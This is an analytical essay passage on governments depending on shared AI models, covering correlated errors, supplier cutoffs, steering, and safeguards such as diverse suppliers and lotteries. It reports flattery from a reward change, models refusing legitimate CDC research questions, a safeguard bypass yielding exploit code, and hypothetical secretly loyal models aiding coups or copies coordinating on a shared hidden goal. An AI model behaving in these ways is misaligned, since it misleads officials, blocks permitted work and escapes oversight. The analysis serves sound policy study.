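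All of this assumes that cities can tell which policy worked and are willing to copy it. Where they never compare results, variety has little value as an experiment, and residents may as well have the policies that are better on average. A shared model can also easily suggest a hundred options, and cities that ask for unusual ones may try more policies than they would have thought of alone.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates over those about whom less is known, and that it loses the benefit of combining several opinions. They find that different algorithms do better on both counts, as long as each is as good as the shared one. They respond that combining the different algorithms into a single one could do at least as well as using them separately, though they are unsure whether this is feasible in practice. Somebody would also have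 to build the different algorithms first, and a government that buys one model to save money has little reason to pay for several.

### When a shared model does better

The strongest argument for sharing a model is that accuracy can make up for lost independence. Under the majority formula given earlier, three independent centers that each err 10% of the time reach a wrong majority decision 2.8% of the time. A single model that errs 2% of the time would produce eight fewer wrong decisions per 1,000, even if all three centers just repeated its answer.

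How good the model has to be depends on how good the centers already are:

| Error of each center | Error of a majority of three | Cut in individual error that a shared model must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 86% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 72% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 48% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 28% |

A moderately better model is enough to justify sharing it when officials decide badly, but the model must be several times better than any of them when they already decide well.

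The case for sharing a model is stronger for real centers, because their errors were never independent. In the earlier example of three agencies whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, the majority was wrong between 5.5% and 14.5% of the time, so a model with a 2% error rate does better. Many decisions are also made by one center alone. A resident who applies for a building permit in one town gets an answer only from that town, so a drop in its error rate from 10% to 2% is a large improvement for the resident, whatever other towns use. Small governments stand to gain the most, because a village with six police officers cannot hire a crime analyst but can consult the same model as Chicago.

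### Errors that nobody disputes

An average error rate leaves out whether anyone is in a position to object. The table divides 1,000 decisions according to whether the three centers agreed:

| | Three independent centers, each wrong 10% of the time | Three centers that follow one model, wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and all agree | 729 | 980 |
| Right, but one center disagrees | 243 | 0 |
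| Wrong, but one center disagrees | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong, and all agree | 1 | 20 |

The shared model reduces wrong decisions from 28 to 20. But with independent centers, at least one center has the right answer in 27 of the 28, as the Energy Department did about Iraq's aluminum tubes. With the shared model, no center has it in any of the 20, so the number of errors without a dissenter rises from one to 20.

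The independent centers disagree in 270 cases. The majority is right in nine out of ten of these, so reviewers would spend most of their time confirming correct decisions. If nobody reviews the disagreements, or if the majority ignores them, the shared model is better. The independent centers can do better only if reviewers use the disagreements to find errors. To bring the centers' total below 20 mistakes, reviewers would need to correct more than eight of the 27 disputed mistakes without overturning too many correct decisions.

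A shared model also repeats its errors. An overworked official may misread one file and get the next one right, but a model that wrongly assesses a rare illness is likely to keep rejecting people who have it, in every office that uses the model. If those people make up 2% of applicants, an error rate of 2% could mean that the system wrongly rejects all of them and makes no other errors.

The average also doesn't show how many places fail at once. Suppose ten cities each prepare for a flood independently, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. On average one city fails, and all ten almost never fail together. If they instead share a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the average falls to 0.2 cities, but all ten fail together 2% of the time. Sharing is still better if ten failures do ten times as much harm as one. But a flooded city needs crews, shelters and hospitals from its neighbors,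 which can't provide them if they are flooded too. In this example, sharing is worse if ten failures at once do more than five times as much harm as ten separate ones.

Hatmi simulated a similar trade-off for a company with 200 employees. Adopting AI without safeguards cut average errors by 38% but raised the worst quarterly losses by 56%. This result follows largely from the assumption that in 8% of quarters, the AI becomes less reliable just as a crisis strikes. Hatmi calls the simulation a stress test rather than a forecast. Without evidence on how often crises and drops in reliability coincide, a government cannot use it to estimate its own risk. But the assumption is reasonable for unprecedented events, when the stakes for officials are highest and models have few similar cases to learn from.

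Hedden and Raghavan, by contrast, expect investigators to find discrimination and other faults more easily when one algorithm produces every outcome than when many interacting algorithms do. An engineer who corrects the shared model also fixes the problem for everyone at once, whereas 50 separate offices would each have to find and fix their own mistakes.

The pymetrics study gives some support to both sides. Bommasani and colleagues could run the same applicants through hundreds of models, which no one can do with hundreds of human managers. But researchers from pymetrics had earlier pooled all the positions and found no racial disparities large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data fell short of the guidelines for Black applicants. They could do this only because the company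 had agreed to share its data with outsiders.

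## Do governments depend on the same AI suppliers, and what power does that give the suppliers?

The harm a shared model can do depends on how many governments rely on it and what they use it for. American federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses. The lists have grown quickly but rarely show whose model an agency depends on. Two government orders in 2026 revealed more, because each cut off many users of one company's models at once.

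Governments that depend on the same AI supplier face three dangers. The model may suddenly become unavailable (interruption), it may give every government the same wrong answer (error), or someone who controls its behavior may use it to push many governments' decisions in one direction (steering).

### Who uses whose model?

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 federal agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Clearer reporting rules probably explain part of the increase. Many uses are office work, but 54% of those at the Department of Justice supported law enforcement. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the main basis for an important decision. Among projects whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or not yet operating.

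More than half of the entries omit how the agency got the system. Contractors built or helped build 63% of the systems in the other 1,600 or so. A contractor's product may run on another company's foundation model, a large AI model that its developer trains once and many organizations then adapt. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense contractors built Anthropic's model Claude into products they sold to the government or used it to help make such products. An agency could therefore depend on Claude without a contract with Anthropic.

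Some entries name the model. FedScoop found that Department of Commerce staff used Claude for analytical reports and that Customs and Border Protection used it, among other models, to summarize documents. But the inventories are too incomplete for anyone to count how many agencies each supplier serves.

Purchasing deals make some models easier for agencies to get. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the federal government, runs a catalog of pre-negotiated prices that eligible state and local governments can also use. The catalog had over $52.5 billion in sales in fiscal year 2025. GSA also runs USAi, a website where federal agencies can try models from leading companies for free. In August 2025, GSA announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of the federal government, and it made similar deals that year with OpenAI, Google and xAI for a dollar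 or less per agency.

Madison wanted each branch of government to have a will of its own. Under these deals, congressional staff, judges' clerks and White House lawyers could all ask the same model about a dispute between their branches. But the deals only make the model available, and nobody has published figures on how much each branch uses it.

Purchasing is also becoming more centralized. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the president ordered agencies in 2025 to consolidate their buying in the General Services Administration (GSA). Consolidation should lower prices, and GSA's catalog lists several competing suppliers, but it also gives one agency a lot of influence over which models the others use.

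Evidence about other governments is more scattered. Pennsylvania tested ChatGPT with state employees in 2024, and the British government signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Nobody seems to have compiled an inventory for American states and cities comparable to the federal one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

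The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, an interested party, argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the danger was small because several weaker models could find the same flaws. Officials worried that bad actors could get past the safeguards, and lifted the restrictions only after Anthropic promised to address the risks.

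On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). All were American organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The order was only a mild test of governments' dependence, because few could have come to rely on a three-day-old model and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order would do far more harm if it applied to a model that cities had used for two years to sort emergency calls. It would also affect cities abroad, whose residents can't vote in the United States and whose governments have no say over American export controls.

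A second supplier might not have helped much. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. Buying from two American companies protects a city if one of them goes bankrupt or has a technical breakdown, but it gives much less protection against a US government decision, which can restrict both.

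### One order to every agency

A government can also interrupt its own agencies' access by barring a supplier. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on it up to six months to phase it out.

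Agencies with very different jobs complied within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services also dropped it. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress designed to be partly independent of the president, did the same. The health department told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it probably lacked a full backup plan. GSA removed Anthropic from its catalog, so state and local buyers who had no part in the dispute could no longer use the catalog to buy from Anthropic.

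The military had the least redundancy. Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model in its classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic*. This is probably one reason the Pentagon needed months to stop using Anthropic, even though the president wanted to drop it immediately.

On March 26 a federal court in California paused the order, and GSA restored Anthropic's models to its catalog and its own systems. In August the court ruled that the ban was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, though it noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose its own AI supplier. Madison's separation of powers worked much as he had hoped, because judges whom the president could not dismiss stopped him. But the court took four weeks to pause the order, which would have been too long for an agency that needed the model during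 a crisis.

The Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic from its contracts under a second law, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### One fault, many users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI traced the problem to changes in how it rewarded the model during training, including a new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had no specific test for this fault before release. In every city using the model, officials who asked it whether a weak plan was sound would have been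 more likely to hear that it was.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which also fixed the problem for everyone at once. Updates work differently when a government runs a model on its own systems. Anthropic cannot update the copies of Claude that the Pentagon has installed. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. An agency with such a copy is safe from a bad update, but it keeps any existing fault until the model is replaced. Each agency that runs its own copy has to make that change separately.

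Safeguards can cause shared errors too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused to answer some of its researchers' questions. Anthropic and its partners later resolved the problem. A rule that makes sense for the general public may be wrong for a disease laboratory, and every health department that used the model would face the same error. To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic added a filter, which it admits blocks more harmless programming requests. Users are at least notified when this happens, and an older model answers instead, but they get no such notice when a model gives bad advice.

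### Steering without giving orders

In May 2025, xAI's model Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the model's instructions. Users noticed almost immediately because the remarks were out of place.

A small bias would be much harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 towns each choose between two equally good bids for a road contract, and a shared model raises the chance of choosing company A from 50% to 55%. About 50 more towns will hire company A, and each can give sensible reasons for its choice. To detect a bias of this size reliably, a town would need records of about 780 similar decisions, which would take 78 years to accumulate at ten a year. Someone could also detect it by collecting one decision from each of the 1,000 towns.

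The party boss is the closest comparison in older American politics. A boss gave orders and could end the career of an official who disobeyed. A supplier is weaker in that it can only shape advice, and officials may reject that advice or switch to a competitor. But a boss had to win loyalty with jobs and contracts, which rivals and reporters could observe, and his power usually stopped at the edge of a city or state. A supplier can influence governments all over the world, and those governments pay to use its product.

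Unlike a boss, a supplier often does not know what each official is deciding. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's questions to Claude or change the installed copies, so it could not have interfered in a particular operation, though it had already shaped the model's general tendencies during training. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers has more opportunity to interfere. A supplier also becomes more like a boss when officials let a model act for them, for example by approving payments, because the model's decisions then take effect without anyone having to accept them.

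The two courts disagreed over how much a supplier's control of training matters, partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model or could access it after delivery. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

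The majority has the better argument on the narrower question of whether a supplier can steer a model without access to it, because training determines how a model behaves wherever it runs. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a similar point about suppliers that can withhold a technology, alter it or attach conditions to it without meaning any harm. But the evidence in the case was weak, consisting largely of questions that Claude had refused to answer and Anthropic's objections to certain uses. The Pentagon could see both, and could test for refusals before it installed a model. Biased advice on questions the model does answer would be a more serious form of steering, but no one presented evidence of that.

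Governments can steer models too. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. Suppliers who saw what happened to Anthropic may be reluctant to insist on their own limits. If they all accept the same terms and change their models to match, buying from several of them will give less protection against steering than it appears to.

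### Could AI replace the people a coup needs?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most worrying version of this argument. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate. A general needs soldiers who will fire, and a president who ignores an election needs officials who will keep working. These people can protect a country by refusing, even when its laws fail. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work, so a small group, or even one person, could seize power without them.

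They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. People at an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that pass every test but act against the government once it has installed them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design, and use it to overpower everyone else.

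Replacing people with copies of one model can make it easier to get an illegal order carried out. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each would obey an illegal order with probability 80%, independently of the others. All 20 would obey only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If copies of one model replace them and all respond alike, a model that is 80% likely to obey raises the chance that all 20 obey to 80%. The model would have to refuse about 99% of the time to be as safe as the commanders. Real commanders watch what others do, so their refusals are not independent and the true gap is smaller. But a model that refused every such order would be safer than any group of people.

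There are several objections to this argument. No government has come close to replacing its soldiers and officials with AI. Many federal uses are still pilots or have not started operating, and a model used to summarize documents cannot carry out arrests. A secret loyalty would have to escape detection by the company's own engineers and outside testers, and one person who knew about it could expose it. Rival companies and state governments would also have powerful AI. The argument rests on scenarios, so it does not support a precise estimate of the risk.

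Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar could reply that conclusive evidence might come too late to act on, and that agencies may hand over the work gradually, without deciding to give up the protection of human refusal. This seems right for armies and police forces, where refusal matters most, but less convincing for offices that issue permits or schedule repairs.

Anyone who accepts the argument also has to decide who should set the limits on what a model will do. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for mass surveillance could restrain a president who wanted to spy on opponents, but Hegseth saw it as an attempt by unelected executives to gain a veto over the military. A company that controls a model's behavior can block an abuse of power and can also impose its own views, so support for such limits depends on whether people fear governments or companies more.

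### Would copies of one model act together?

Madison argued that a majority is less able to oppress others when its members lack a shared motive or have difficulty coordinating. The same two barriers may also restrain copies of an AI model that work for different governments.

In everyday use, copies of the same model have no common aim, because each follows its own user's instructions. A copy negotiating for a city and one negotiating for the county will argue for opposite sides. But if training has left an unwanted goal in the model, every copy has it. Adding copies does not create the variety of interests that Madison expected from a larger republic.

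Copies of an AI may also find it easier to coordinate than people do. They can exchange messages in seconds, and because they reason alike, each can guess what the others will do without one. Copies in separate, closed networks cannot exchange messages, so how hard it is to coordinate, which once depended on distance, now depends partly on how governments connect their systems.

Copies of a model are not necessarily more dangerous than a human majority. Suppose the chance of a harmful shared goal is one in 100 and the chance of coordination is one in two. The chance of both is one in 200, lower than the one in 50 in the earlier example of Madison's reasoning. But if the harmful goal is ten times as likely as developers thought, the chance of both rises to one in 20, and the difficulty of coordinating does little to reduce it.

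### Rival suppliers, open models and contracts

A government that loses one company's model can probably find an adequate substitute for many tasks. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 order, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI found the same software flaws as Fable 5 did.

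Competition between suppliers helps most when a single company interrupts its service or steers its AI's answers, since two competitors are unlikely to want the same bias. It protects less against error, because models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes. prue adds that leading companies use similar designs and overlapping training data, and that most of their models run on Nvidia chips. A serious flaw in those chips could disable several suppliers at once.

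A government can also use an open-weight model, which it downloads and runs on its own computers. The developer cannot withdraw or secretly change a copy the government already has. But the government needs hardware and skilled staff, and must fix problems itself. The model also keeps whatever errors and biases it acquired in training. If 100 cities download the same model, they are independent of the supplier but no more likely to catch each other's mistakes.

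Contracts can limit what either side may do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its Pentagon agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, DW reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed some of the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Both men's companies had a stake in the deal. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use, so its own limits worked only if the Pentagon respected them or a court enforced them.

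Agencies could get better terms by learning from each other, but they often do not. GAO found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA, did not systematically record what they had learned from buying AI, such as which contract terms on data and testing had worked. All four agreed to start collecting these lessons. A supplier that has negotiated with dozens of agencies will know more about such terms than an agency negotiating its first contract.

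### A cheaper expert for small governments

AI may also make small governments more independent of larger ones. A village that cannot afford a lawyer, an engineer and a grant writer has to hire consultants, ask the county, or go without. With a cheap model, its clerk could draft a grant application, check a contractor's estimate, or find the clause in a county policing contract that lets the village cancel. The villages near Chicago had good patrols but lacked money and specialists. AI could supply some of the expertise, but it could not replace their broken police cars or run a crime laboratory.

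Being small does not seem to prevent a federal agency from using AI. On average, large agencies reported 211 uses each in 2025 and small ones reported five, and the large agencies' share of the total rose from 69% to 76% in a year. But small agencies have fewer than 1,000 employees, so five uses is more than five per 1,000 employees. The Department of Veterans Affairs, with over 400,000 employees, reported about 370 uses, or fewer than one per 1,000. The comparison is rough, because one use may serve a single office and another a whole hospital system, and only 11 small agencies reported any uses.

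A village that turns from its county to an AI model may be exchanging one dependence for another. Under the Lakewood Plan, a city that relied on the county for policing could complain to county officials, and its residents could vote in county elections. A village that relies on an AI company is one customer among millions and has no vote. But it can switch companies more easily than it can move to another county, and it can check the advice of the model and the county's experts against each other. Keeping both is cheaper than it used to be because the model costs so little. A village that dismisses its engineer or lets its agreement with the county lapse will have only the model to rely on.

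## What could keep decision centers independent when all of them use AI?

Governments that use AI can keep some of their independence, but no single measure protects them from all three risks of error, interruption and steering. Few of the proposals have a track record in government, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, forecasting experiments and simulations.

### Different models for different centers

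Cities could buy from different suppliers. If three suppliers serve equal numbers of cities and one withdraws its model or slants its answers, two thirds of the cities carry on as before. This protects mainly against a supplier cutting off service or steering decisions, and less against errors, because models from rival suppliers often make the same ones.

For machines, Jones recommends backups that use different technologies, come from different manufacturers, and do not share control, power or location. A city can apply the same list to AI by asking which foundation model each product runs on, where the servers are, and whether one government could order both suppliers to stop. It can also back up a language model with something that works differently. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer from an Australian research group, suggests human review and rule-based checks.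 Before buying, the city can run both systems on a few hundred old cases and count how many both get wrong.

Every extra supplier means another contract, another security review and more staff training. Some centers will also have to use a model worse than the best one available.

### Models trained to err differently

A developer could instead train several models that fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether this is possible for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a loan, when there is only one set of training data. This approach addresses only error, since one developer could still withdraw or steer all the models.

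A training method is called monoculture robust if it returns several models that are each accurate and keeps the chance that they all misjudge the same person below a chosen limit. The stricter version applies this limit to each person, while the weaker version applies it to the average over the population.

Separate datasets would make independence easy. If a method misjudges a certain applicant with probability q, then the probability that k models trained on k independent datasets all misjudge that applicant is qᵏ. The main theorem gives a similar guarantee for models that share one dataset. Training often involves random choices, which are determined by a number called a seed. The theorem applies to methods whose verdict on a person depends mainly on the seed and hardly at all on which data the developer happened to collect. Specifically, two models trained with the same seed on independent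 datasets must agree about that person with probability at least 1 − ρ.

The developer then trains k models on one dataset, each with a new seed. If q is below one half, the following holds for all but an unlucky share of possible datasets, and that share is at most √ρ:

P(all k models misjudge the person) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

For three models with q = 5% and ρ = 0.0001, there is at least a 99% probability of drawing a dataset for which the chance that all three misjudge the applicant is at most 0.11³, or about 0.13%. In the other 1% of cases, the theorem guarantees nothing. Three copies of one model would all misjudge the applicant 5% of the time. The method works because few seeds lead to the wrong answer when q is small, and each model gets its own random seed.

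The drawback is that a method this stable needs data roughly in proportion to 1/ρ² or more, which here means tens of millions of times as much as an ordinary method. Training three models on separate data takes only three times as much, and Cohen and colleagues consider that the better choice unless a developer needs the stability for another reason. When data is limited, they suggest splitting it. Two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than a single model trained on all the data fails, but the proof assumes that the method can learn a rule that fits every case perfectly.

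No training method can make up for people who are missing from the data. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random sample of N records contains none of its members with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If the group is 1 in 1,000 people, this probability is 37% with 1,000 records and 0.7% with 5,000. When the sample contains no one from the group, all the models trained on it may reject qualified members of the group, even if each model uses a different random seed.

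Sharing a foundation model adds another common cause of failure. If three agencies adapt the same model and it handles some kinds of cases badly, all three are likely to fail on those cases, even if they do everything else separately. The three laboratories failed in much the same way with the unusual chemical.

### Different information, instructions and principals

Centers that use the same model can still give it different evidence, different instructions and different principals, meaning the people or bodies it works for. For example, a housing office's model might work from application forms while the auditor's model works from tax records and reports of home visits. Using different evidence mainly reduces shared error. Different instructions also help, as they did when Begin and colleagues gave copies of a model different roles, but they cannot supply a fact that every copy lacks.

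Giving each office's model a separate principal protects against steering by officials. If the mayor's staff write the instructions for both the permit office's model and the inspector's model, one self-serving instruction can affect both. Madison's advice to keep the branches out of each other's appointments applies here, so the city council should control the auditor's model, including its contract and logs. Separate principals do not stop the supplier from steering the models, because it trained every copy.

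Collecting separate evidence is expensive and requires more agencies to hold private information about residents. To save money, agencies may buy the same database or send the second reviewer a file that contains the first reviewer's conclusion.

An AI reviewer can easily adopt such a conclusion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each version diagnosed each case alone, then again after seeing a doctor's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. When the doctor had missed the right diagnosis, the share of answers that included it fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. It fell by 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o but hardly changed for versions of Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning.

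Good reasoning from the doctor raised the share by 20.4 points, partly because the models copied the answer. Sharing conclusions therefore makes sense for a team that wants one good answer, but it weakens a reviewer whose job is to catch the team's mistakes. The models also repeated 32% of the doctor's potentially fatal suggestions. Lopez and colleagues cut this to 5% by keeping only suggestions that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by having its model analyze the evidence before showing it anyone else's conclusion.

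### Human judgment before AI advice

Officials can also record their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. This gives them a chance to catch its errors. It also makes steering easier to detect, because the city can compare officials' first and final judgments to see which way the advice moves them.

Judging a case before consulting the AI seems to reduce overall accuracy only slightly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 American physicians diagnose up to six cases each with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who judged first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% before they consulted it. However, the doctors who started with the AI scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, so judging first may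 reduce accuracy on the decisions that matter most. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that accuracy improved substantially whether physicians diagnosed first or used the AI throughout.

The order in which people read things also matters. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary and customer reviews of Amazon products. The summary had more influence on people who saw it first, while the reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. Shopping is very different from government, but the result suggests officials should read the file before its AI summary.

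People who have already made a judgment still move a long way toward the AI's. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave the AI's advice about half the weight in their final assessments, and more under time pressure. Participants in a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gave a weight of 0.65 to an "enterprise AI" and 0.55 to a human expert. When the 27 people in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) disagreed with an AI, they were more likely to adopt its answer the less confident they were in their first one. AI advice may therefore have the most influence on cases that people find hard.

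Such weights are enough to make officials' errors alike. Suppose each official's final estimate gives weight w to the same AI estimate and 1 − w to their own. If all the original errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between two officials' final errors is:

ρ = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

If officials give the AI's advice a weight (w) of 0.5, the correlation between their final judgments is 0.5, and ten officials count as 1.8 independent ones. With a weight of 0.65, the correlation is 0.78, and they count as about 1.3. The judgments they made before consulting the AI remain as independent as they were, but they help only if someone uses them. A city could require a second official to review any case in which the AI changed the first official's mind.

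The record should also stay hidden from the AI. In a sample of 58 cases from the doctors' trial, the AI's answers contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though the AI was instructed to analyze the case independently first.

Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably replace an independent first judgment. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Judging first took about a minute longer per case in the doctors' trial, though that difference could be due to chance. The larger risk is that busy officials will enter a careless first judgment or quietly ask a chatbot for one.

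### Staff who can still work without AI

An office whose staff can do the work without AI can keep operating when a supplier, a court or a president cuts off its model. Its staff are also better able to notice the model's mistakes. But people may lose skills they no longer practice, and recent evidence on this is mixed.

The best-known warning comes from colonoscopy, where software can point out growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

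Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
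| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant before-to-after change in either group. Their data would be hard to reconcile with a fall as steep as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different growths. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Neither study can show what happens to an official who has gone five years without writing a decision unaided.

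An office can keep its staff in practice by doing some cases by hand. If AI halves the time each case takes, doing a tenth of the cases without it requires 10% more staff time than using it for everything. With that extra staff time, the office can handle 55% of its usual cases if the model becomes unavailable. An office that never practiced can handle 50%, even if its staff have forgotten nothing. Because practice adds little capacity, an office that practices also has to decide in advance which cases can wait.

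### Lotteries for scarce places

Employers, scholarship funds and job-training programs that share a model may all turn down the same people. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes leaving part of the choice to chance. This addresses shared error and also weakens steering in close cases, because a small change in someone's rank no longer decides whether they get a place.

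Jain and colleagues start from the philosopher John Broome's view of fairness. If two people need one kidney and their claims are almost equal, Broome thinks it unfair to give the slightly weaker claimant no chance. He favors a lottery in which a stronger claim brings a better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that such a lottery can be very unfair when the claims are far apart. Jain and colleagues accept this objection and recommend a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the strongest candidates and draws lots only among those near the cutoff.

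Suppose three programs each have 100 grants for the same 400 applicants and use the same ranking. If each funds its top 100, the same 100 people win all three grants and the other 300 get nothing. If each program instead gives 50 grants to the top 50 applicants and draws lots for the rest among the next 100, each of those 100 people has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of missing all three grants. The number who get nothing falls to about 263, although the programs award no more grants than before. The 250 people at the bottom of the ranking still have no chance. The programs must hold separate draws, because a shared draw would again choose the same people.

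The loss of accuracy from a partial lottery can be small. In one simulation, a partial lottery lowered the expected share of successful choices by about 2% and cut the number of people rejected everywhere by more than 20% when there were more than two decision makers. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss data on 78,294 unemployed people to select those most at risk of staying out of work for at least a year. The predictions were right about 63% of the time, and a partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points.

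Another version uses disagreement between models to decide who enters the lottery, since the ranking is already partly arbitrary where models disagree. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People whom every model selected got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many models had selected them. With one type of model, the loss was 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size around the cutoff.

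Lotteries suit decisions about scarce places but not most other decisions. Jain and colleagues reject them for criminal trials because a court has to determine whether each defendant is guilty. For the same reason, a city should not draw lots over whether a bridge is safe. If the law entitles every eligible person to a benefit, officials should correct wrongful rejections rather than draw lots.

### Measuring shared errors and limiting suppliers

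Governments need to measure shared errors in order to manage them. A state auditor could give every agency the same 500 settled cases each year and publish how often two or more agencies got the same case wrong. Staff working without AI should also take the test, to show which cases are hard for everyone. Gradient Institute also advises watching for suspicious agreement, especially when every AI system gives the same answer in an ambiguous or new situation.

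Measurement can reveal both error and steering, but it can't prevent either by itself. It also requires cases with known right answers, and many of them if agencies rarely fail together. Two agencies that fail together 1% of the time would do so on only about five of 500 cases. The auditor should publish only the failure rates, because publishing the cases could show fraudsters which applications get past every reviewer.

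A limit on any one supplier's share would protect mainly against interruption and steering. If no company could serve more than a third of a state's emergency call centers, one company's failure would affect at most a third of them. The state would have to count foundation models as well as vendors. Some centers would have to accept a worse model, and someone would have to decide which centers. An office that can tell every city whose AI to buy would be a new source of central control. Paying cities to choose a less common supplier would leave the choice with them, though it would cost more.

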